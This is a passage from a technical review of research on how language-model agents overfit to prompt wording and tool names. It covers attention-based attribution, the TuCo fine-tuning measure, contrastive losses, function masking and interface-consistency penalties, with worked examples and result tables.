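Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Gong and colleagues found three heads in Qwen3-8B that attend more to the formatting instructions after an execution verb, which suggests that these heads use the instructions to open a call. They tested this by copying each head's output from the execution run into the analysis run. This turned 17.8% of the analysis requests from text replies into calls for one head, 4.9% for another and 0% for the third. The largest effect in the published list, 36.9%, came from a different head that added almost nothing directly to the marker's score. Its influence must have passed through later parts of the network, which isn't visible in attention weights on the formatting instructions.

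A common way to explain a response is to average the attention weights of all heads. This worked well for some models in earlier tests of context attribution and badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead used ablation to learn which heads to trust. Their method is AT2, one of those in the planted-text test. It gives each piece of text s the score

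score(s) = θ₁a₁(s) + θ₂a₂(s) + … + θ_H a_H(s)

where a_h(s) is the total attention that head h pays to the tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ_h is the learned weight of that head. Plain averaging is the special case in which every head has the same weight.

Suppose a model has two attention heads. When the model chooses an action, the first head puts 0.6 of its attention on the goal and 0.4 on the observation, and the second puts 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the heads gives the goal 0.35 and the observation 0.65. If ablations show that only the first head's attention predicts the effect of removing text, AT2 might learn weights of 1 and 0 for the two heads. The goal then scores 0.6 and the observation 0.4, which reverses the ranking.

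To learn the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 versions of each of 2,000 example prompts, removing a random half of the tokens each time. They adjusted the weights to maximize the correlation between the scores of the remaining tokens and the log-odds of the original response. This takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but scoring a new prompt then takes less than half the time of one pass.

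They tested AT2 on news summaries, questions about documents and the written thoughts of a reasoning model. AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as ContextCite did with many ablations per prompt, and better than average attention or gradient norms. Its advantage over average attention was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, the attention head with the highest learned weight attended to the relevant distances, while averaging gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word. Head weights learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as weights learned from the task itself.

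Attention weights can therefore predict influence, but only after someone has measured influence by other means and used those measurements to choose the heads. Fine-tuning may change which heads matter, so comparing an agent before and after training would require separate head weights for each version. The tests didn't include prompts with action lists and inventories.

### How much of a response comes from fine-tuning

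Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measured how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's processing of a particular prompt. The method needs both the original model and the fine-tuned one. At every layer, it passes the fine-tuned model's current hidden state through the original version of that layer. Whatever the original layer would have added to the state is the pre-training component. The fine-tuning component is what the fine-tuned layer actually adds, minus the pre-training component. If P and F are the sums of these two components over all layers, taken at the last token of the prompt, then

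TuCo = |F| / (|P| + |F|)

where |F| is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in F. The result lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0. The original model's first layer adds 1 and its second layer doubles the state, so it ends at 2. After fine-tuning, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds nothing, so the state also ends at 2. Given the fine-tuned model's states, the original layers would have added 1 and then 2, so P = 3. The fine-tuning component is 2 − 1 = 1 in the first layer and 0 − 2 = −2 in the second, so F = −1. TuCo is therefore 1/4, although the two models end in the same state. TuCo can also be zero even when fine-tuning has changed the layers, because components of 1 and −1 in different layers cancel out.

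Nuti and colleagues found that TuCo is higher for chats, which resemble fine-tuning data, than for ordinary web text. In eight of nine models, the chat scored higher in at least 89% of comparisons. They also multiplied the fine-tuning component by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 while the model ran, which changed its answers to questions about politics, religion and personality.

TuCo gives one number for the whole prompt, so it doesn't show which tokens or prompt parts fine-tuning made more influential. By the last token, the hidden state combines information from the goal, the observation and the action list. A researcher could compute TuCo for the kitchen prompt with and without its goal, but a difference would show only that the goal changes the size of fine-tuning's contribution, not whether that contribution made the agent more likely to take the mug.

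The measure may be better suited to comparing whole prompt formulations. If TuCo were high for the kitchen scene under P0 and much lower under P3, that would suggest the effects of training fade when the template is unfamiliar. Nuti and colleagues found some evidence of a similar pattern across languages. When they translated harmful requests, Llama 2 13B had the highest TuCo for English and the lowest for Malayalam, and the order matched how common each language is on the web. But the pattern didn't hold for Gemma 7B, where Japanese requests had a lower TuCo than Malayalam or Swahili ones in 88% of comparisons, although Japanese is far more common online.

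## Experiments that change the prompts used in training

Researchers train two agents on the same task with different prompts and compare how they respond to new wording. Apart from chance differences between training runs, any difference in their responses must come from the training prompts, so these experiments give the most direct evidence that training prompts affect what an agent focuses on. Some studies vary the prompt's layout, rules or tool names. Others add a penalty to the training loss when the model treats equivalent prompts differently.

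### Four formulations instead of one

Aissi and colleagues trained agents on formulations P0 to P3, picking one at random for each episode. They kept the number of training steps the same, so these agents had about a quarter as much practice with each formulation as an agent trained on one alone. In the household game TWC-Medium, mean success over the four formulations rose from 80% after training on P0 alone to 88% for the 78-million-parameter Flan-T5, and from 83% to 87% for the 780-million-parameter model. In BabyAI-Text, it rose from 38% to 49% for the smaller model and from 63% to 85% for the larger one. None of the four agents trained on all the formulations did significantly better under one formulation than another.

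The researchers then wrote a fifth formulation, P4, which no agent had trained on. It reuses the introduction from P3 but puts the sections in a new order and gives them new labels, such as "What you see" for the observation. Under P4 in TWC-Medium, the agents trained on four formulations succeeded in 77% of episodes (Flan-T5 78M), 80% (Flan-T5 780M) and 66% (GPT-Neo). Both Flan-T5 models did significantly worse under P4 than under the formulations they had trained on.

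These scores are not clearly better than those that agents trained on a single formulation achieved on unseen ones. The 78M agent trained on P0 averaged 80% over four formulations and exceeded 90% under P0, so it must have averaged between 73% and 77% under the three it had never seen. The same calculation gives 77% to 81% for the 780M agent. The agents trained on four formulations did about as well on P4, which they had not seen. This comparison is rough, because P4 may be harder than the others and there are no published results for the P0 agents on it. But it suggests that much of the benefit of training on four formulations came from practice with those four, and less from a general ability to read new ones.

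### Pulling hidden states together

Training on four formulations also left the agents' hidden states grouped by template. Aissi and colleagues therefore tried a contrastive loss, which compares two squared distances between hidden states. One, d_same, is the distance between two versions of the same situation, written in different formulations. The other, d_other, is the distance to a different situation. The loss is

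contrastive loss = max(d_same − d_other + 1, 0)

If d_same is 3 and d_other is 0.5, the loss is 3.5, and training can reduce it by moving the two versions closer together or the other situation further away. If d_same is 0.5 and d_other is 2, the loss is zero and neither distance needs to change. The researchers averaged this loss over pairs of formulations, multiplied it by 0.5 and added it to the usual PPO loss.

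An agent trained this way plays the game only under P0. Its training software rewrites situations from those games in P1, P2 and P3, but only to compute the contrastive loss, so the agent never earns a reward for acting under them. It nevertheless did better than the agent that had practised all four in most comparisons:

| | Trained on all four formulations | Trained on P0 with the contrastive loss |
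|---|---|---|
| 78M, TWC-Medium, mean of P0 to P3 | 88% | 94% |
| 780M, TWC-Medium, mean of P0 to P3 | 87% | 89% |
| 78M, TWC-Medium, P4 | 77% | 92% |
| 780M, TWC-Medium, P4 | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, TWC-Medium, P4 | 66% | 76% |
| 78M, BabyAI-Text, mean of P0 to P3 | 49% | 52% |
| 780M, BabyAI-Text, mean of P0 to P3 | 85% | 82% |

The strongest result is the 78M model's 92% on P4. Its scores there had a reported spread of 2 percentage points, compared with 11 for the four-formulation agent. The 780M model's differences are small relative to their spreads.

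The method worked less well in BabyAI-Text. The 78M agent still failed in almost half of its episodes, and its success differed significantly between formulations (p = 0.003). GPT-Neo did about equally well under P0, P1 and P2 but worse under the prose of P3. Aissi and colleagues suggest that the amount of exploration in this game makes it hard to preserve the meaning of paraphrased text. The 78M model also had trouble learning the game, and a contrastive loss can't transfer a skill to other formulations if the agent hasn't learned it under P0.

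In TWC-Medium, the loss raised the 78M model's similarity between formulations to 0.806, compared with 0.371 for the four-formulation agent, and lowered similarity within a formulation from 0.991 to 0.907. Hidden states for two different kitchens in the same formulation were still more alike, on average, than those for one kitchen in two formulations. This was also true of the 780M model (0.939 within a formulation, 0.812 between formulations) and GPT-Neo (0.994 within, 0.94 between). An agent can evidently act well under several formulations while its hidden states still differ by formulation.

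The saliency maps also became more even across formulations. Accuracy on the quiz about household objects rose to 63%, compared with 50% after training on four formulations. On counting objects, it rose to 52%, compared with 25%. Aissi and colleagues attribute these gains to better knowledge of the environment. But the contrastive loss adds no facts about household objects, so the model may instead have become better at handling the quiz's unfamiliar wording.

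The method's success depends on where in the network researchers apply the loss. Success rates across the four formulations were 91% to 97% when the loss used the hidden state of the prompt's first token, and 66% to 85% when it used the average over all tokens. In GPT-Neo the first token can't attend to later ones, so the researchers added an extra token at the start and let it attend to the whole prompt. The loss worked best in this model when applied to the earliest layers.

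### Rules that stay the same throughout training

P0 to P3 carry the same information, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring the differences between them. Changing a rule in the prompt is a harder test, because an agent that ignores the new rule will act wrongly. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised training with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules change between training and testing. In a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The training prompts count the jack, queen and king as 10 each, and the test prompts count them as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the training prompts list compass directions as the possible moves, and the test prompts list relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right".

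Both methods started from the same model, an 11-billion-parameter Llama that can also process images, after it had received some supervised training. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, measured as the share of games solved in the card task and the share of individual steps that were correct in the navigation task.

| Changed rule | Starting point | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
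|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Chu and colleagues conclude that models memorise under supervised training and generalise under reinforcement learning. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced supervised training's failure to generalise but attribute it to the training prompts, whose rules never changed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts call the moves up, down, left and right. The test prompts replace these names with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols and define each one.

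After training on the correct moves alone, Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones. To find out why, the researchers built a "fake" environment in which the prompt told the model to answer with numbers, but the game accepted only the original commands. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers. Early in training it had mostly used the commands in the prompt, but it lost this ability as training continued.

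Lin, Sang and colleagues attribute this to what varies in the training data. The positions of the boxes change between examples, so the model has to use them to predict the right move. The list of commands is always the same and doesn't help the model choose a move, so the model can learn to ignore it. They tested this explanation by replacing the four commands in each training example with four random words and stating in the prompt what each one meant. The table shows the results for Qwen.

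| Sokoban training | Original commands | Numbers | Letters | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Moves only, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 92% | 84% | 0% |
| Moves with written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 73% | 22% | 3% |
| Written reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 76% | 55% | 0% |

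Varying the commands almost eliminated the problem, with no change to the training method. Llama showed the same pattern, rising from 0% to between 85% and 91% on the renamed commands. This is some of the clearest evidence that the training prompts determine whether a model uses a given part of its prompt. Others had suggested that reinforcement learning generalises better because it keeps the model close to its original version. Keeping the model close during this training also helped, but less than varying the commands did.

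A frozen prompt does not fully explain Chu and colleagues' results, though, because their reinforcement-learning agents also trained under a single rule and still improved under the other one. Those agents had several attempts at each problem, with feedback after each, and generalised better when allowed more attempts. In the Sokoban results, adding written reasoning to the supervised examples raised Qwen from 0% to 80% on numbers and 73% on letters without varying the commands. These scores are close to those of the reinforcement-learning agent, which also writes out its reasoning. Some of the difference that people attribute to the training method may therefore come from whether the model reasons before it answers.

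When the jack, queen and king in the card game counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in an earlier test by Chu and colleagues, Qwen scored 6% after training on answers alone and 7% after training on answers with varied rules. With written reasoning, it scored 86%. This rule introduces numbers above 10, which never appear in training, so a model may read the rule correctly and then fail at the arithmetic. When the three cards counted as 5, a number that does appear in training, varied rules raised accuracy from 23% to 71%.

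Lin, Sang and colleagues conclude that supervised training can match reinforcement learning, but their comparison favours supervised training. Their reinforcement-learning version of Llama was a weak baseline, solving only 43% of puzzles with the original commands. The written reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They also used average test scores, including scores on the tests with changed rules, to choose which saved version of each model to report. These problems don't undermine the finding about varied commands, where the results compared are 0% and about 90%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly emphasises data for vision-language models, and its method filters the supervised examples.

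### Hiding the names of tools

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained tool-use models with a method similar to the random command words in Sokoban. In *Hammer*, they replaced the names of functions and their parameters with random strings during training, and changed the correct answers to match. With this method, which they call function masking, a name such as "fetch_data" becomes an arbitrary string that differs from one example to the next, and only the description shows what the function does. They also randomised the parameters' default values and moved them into the descriptions.

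The researchers masked names because the same name can mean different things in different tools. A model that has learned to query a database with "fetch_data" may choose a new function with that name even though it calls an outside service. A parameter called "timeout" may take a whole number of seconds in the training data and text such as "10s" elsewhere. When the researchers hid the names in a test set, the performance of an existing 1-billion-parameter model dropped sharply, although the descriptions contained all the necessary information. The performance of their own model, trained with masked names, dropped much less.

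Lin, Wen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for one pass through a data set and varied the share of examples with masked names. With a large share, the model learned more slowly on that data set but did better on a different benchmark. Familiar names help when the test uses the same ones, which is also why a model learns to rely on them in ordinary training.

The published gains come from both masking and extra training data. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with masking averaged 74.9 out of 100 on five sets of tool-use tasks, compared with 67.7 for an existing model with the same base and the same main training data. At 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 70.9 and 66.8. The new models were also trained on 7,500 extra examples in which no available function fits the request and the right answer is to call none. The effect of masking on its own is clearest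 in the experiment that varied the share of hidden names.

### Penalising different choices under equivalent interfaces

Masking removes the information in a name but leaves other shortcuts, such as a tool's position in the list. Tajdini and colleagues try to remove these too with Cross-Interface Policy Regularization, which has three steps.

The first step replaces all names with neutral identifiers, so that "forecast(city, date)" becomes "function_01(arg_01, arg_02)". When people use the finished agent, software makes the same replacement and converts the agent's calls back to the original names. Masking is used only in training, so the finished agent's prompts contain ordinary names.

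In the second step, the researchers make an altered copy of each training interface. They add a worse version of every tool, such as one whose description calls it deprecated or slower, or one that lacks a needed argument. They then give all the tools new identifiers and shuffle them. Because they built the copy, they know which of its tools corresponds to which tool in the original.

The third step compares the agent's choices under the two interfaces and penalises differences. If p(a) is the probability of action a under the altered interface and q(a) is the probability of the matching action under the neutral one, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

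D = sum over actions of p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

Suppose the agent gives a forecast tool, a weather-history tool and no call probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 under the neutral interface. If new tool identifiers change these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.32. If the agent instead moves a probability of 0.3 from the forecast tool to its degraded twin, the penalty is much larger because the twin doesn't exist in the neutral interface. Its q is therefore zero, and the researchers substitute a tiny number to keep the penalty finite. With 10⁻¹², the penalty is about 7.7.

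The penalty has two forms. The first keeps a response fixed except for its identifiers and compares the agent's choices at each step. The second has the agent write new responses under both interfaces and compares its average choices, because the agent may need to reason differently when degraded twins are present. Both forms match actions, so the text of the correct call can differ between the interfaces. Comparing next tokens directly would penalise that difference.

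### The effect of neutral names and the effect of the penalty

Tajdini and colleagues tested the agents on 2,501 requests, first with the original tools and then with changes not used in training. The changes included typing errors, misleading extra tools, and cheaper or faster copies of the right tool. In the table, "changed" is the mean accuracy over three groups of such changes, and the gap is the difference from the original accuracy in percentage points.

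| | Qwen2.5-3B: original | Changed | Gap | Qwen3.5-4B: original | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.7% | 33.9% | 29.8 | 84.2% | 73.9% | 10.2 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 40.6% | 32.7 | 84.8% | 76.4% | 8.4 |
| GRPO, neutral names at test only | 70.7% | 49.5% | 21.2 | 84.6% | 73.4% | 11.1 |
| GRPO on neutral and altered interfaces | 74.0% | 54.2% | 19.8 | 84.8% | 79.7% | 5.1 |
| The same, with the penalty | 74.9% | 56.1% | 18.8 | 85.0% | 80.7% | 4.2 |

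Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap between Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the original tools and its accuracy on the changed tools, so the model became more sensitive by the definition of prompt overfitting. But its accuracy rose on every group of tests, and its accuracy on the changed tools remained about the same share of its accuracy on the original tools (53% before training and 55% after). For Qwen3.5-4B, the gap narrowed.

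Most of the reduction in Qwen2.5-3B's gap came from neutral names. Switching to them at test time, without any new training, narrowed the gap by 11.5 points, and training on the altered interfaces narrowed it by another 1.4. In Qwen3.5-4B, neutral names alone widened the gap by 2.7 points, and training on the altered interfaces then narrowed it by 6.0. The penalty had the smallest effect in both models, narrowing the gap by a further 1.0 point in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.9 in Qwen3.5-4B. Tajdini and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so a difference of one point could be due to chance.

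The benefit of neutral names also comes partly from the design of the tests. When the user asks for a cheap or fast tool, the familiar name belongs to the worse tool, so hiding the names removes a misleading cue without showing that the agent has learned to ignore it. With the original names, the fully trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.7% on these tests, no better than the 29.6% of the agent trained with ordinary GRPO. With neutral names and the same tool order, the two scored 60.5% and 59.7%, respectively.

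The new training reduced the agent's reliance on position. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the same tests with neutral names. Every row except the first includes the penalty.

| Altered interface in training | Right tool before the worse copy | Worse copy first |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 59.7% | 32.4% |
| One added tool, not shuffled | 70.8% | 16.5% |
| Shuffled tools | 36.3% | 59.9% |
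| Degraded twins, shuffled | 60.5% | 46.9% |

An agent that chose by the stated cost would score the same in both columns. Training with one added tool made the agent favour earlier positions, and shuffling alone made it favour later ones. Only training with degraded twins, which forces the agent to compare descriptions, brought the two scores close together. Without the penalty, the last row's scores were 56.7% and 46.7%, so almost all of the improvement when the worse copy came first was due to the altered interfaces.

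Another weakness is how the scoring defines "correct". For Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all the improvement came from tests in which the user expressed no preference about cost or speed and only asked for a description of the tools first, yet the scoring counted choosing the more expensive copy as an error. It also failed the agent for describing both options for changing a burger order, recommending the cheaper one and asking whether to proceed. The agent trained with the penalty made no call in 388 more of the 30,012 cases than the ordinary GRPO agent.

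The method did less well on other benchmarks. In simulated conversations with shop customers, Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.3 out of 100 with the original tools after the full training, compared with 66.7 after ordinary GRPO, and it scored lower under every group of interface changes too. The gap between its scores with the original and changed interfaces was smaller, but mainly because its original score was lower. On a benchmark with corrupted tool names, the penalty lowered the same model's accuracy with neutral names from 49.0% to 39.7%. The penalty may help with some interface changes and hurt with others.

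Tajdini and colleagues also applied the method to AgentLM-7B, whose reward on WebShop had fallen from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" became "find" and "press". They trained a copy of the model to make the same choices under neutral and relabelled names as the original made under the old names. The new agent scored 81.0 with neutral names, up from 75.7, and 76.0 when it saw "find" and "press" directly. The 76.0 reflects a change in the agent itself, because no software was hiding the names. They published only a comparison of the model before and after training, which can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of practice with neutral names.

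The trained agent still scored zero when the names were swapped, so that "search" clicked and "click" searched. It can evidently use the descriptions when names are meaningless, and it can handle names that fit, but it follows the name when the name and description conflict. It had no reason to learn otherwise, because the neutral names in its training were uninformative but never misleading. Training on some examples with swapped names would test whether an agent can learn to follow the description instead.

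### Paraphrases with conflicting gradients

When a model trains on several paraphrases of a request, each one produces its own gradient, and ordinary training averages them. Sadrieh measured how much these gradients conflict during instruction tuning. The gradients from at least two paraphrases had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 63% in an 8-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. The conflict was greatest in the early layers.

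The paraphrases' gradients agreed much more than chance would predict, even though at least two of them disagreed in sign on 57% of parameters. Each training set had about five usable paraphrases, and if five gradients had random signs, at least two would disagree on 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 94% of parameters. The gradients' average cosine similarity was also clearly positive, at 0.54.

Sadrieh tested whether removing conflicts between the gradients from different paraphrases makes a model more consistent. One method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20% of each paraphrase's gradient values by magnitude. For each parameter, it then picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the values with that sign. If a parameter's gradients from three paraphrases are 4, 3 and −1, ordinary averaging gives 2 and Prompt-TIES gives 3.5. A second method drops values at random instead of by magnitude.

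Sadrieh measured how much a model's score on the same example varied between wordings, counting only examples the model could solve under at least one wording. Both methods roughly halved this variance on two small models, though one of them, a Llama model, became somewhat less accurate. The advantage disappeared on two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only small added matrices instead of all the weights. In a sample of six difficult examples, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every wording for four, but one of those four answers was wrong.

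Mixing paraphrases at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. Adding more paraphrases generally raised accuracy, but by smaller amounts each time. A contrastive loss and a consistency penalty, similar in purpose to the methods of Aissi and colleagues and Tajdini and colleagues, did not reliably reduce the variance. The consistency penalty gave the best results of any method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. On the Llama models, the consistency penalty made outputs more alike for familiar tasks and wordings, but not for new ones.

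The contrastive loss aligned the hidden states at the end of the answer but had little effect at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to respond. Sadrieh therefore moved the loss to the last token of the prompt in the two small models. The hidden states there became much more similar for different wordings of the same example, relative to those for different examples. This did not make either model's answers more consistent, as the variance did not improve. Accuracy stayed about the same in one model and fell by 4.4 points in the other.

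This is a reason for caution about the contrastive agents, but it doesn't contradict their results. Sadrieh tested the models on new kinds of task, while Aissi and colleagues changed only the wording of a game the agent had already learned. The losses also acted on different parts of the network, at the last token in one study and the first in the other. And Sadrieh studied single answers after supervised training, not sequences of actions after reinforcement learning.

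The studies also measure different things. The agent studies report average success under each formulation or interface, not how consistent the individual choices are. The 78M contrastive agent succeeded in about 94% of household games, so the games it failed can't have differed much between formulations, but it may have taken different routes to the goal. Qwen2.5-3B failed on more than 40% of the changed requests even with the penalty, so its behavior could differ much more between formulations. Counting how often an agent picks the same action in the same situation under every formulation would show whether training made its decisions more consistent.
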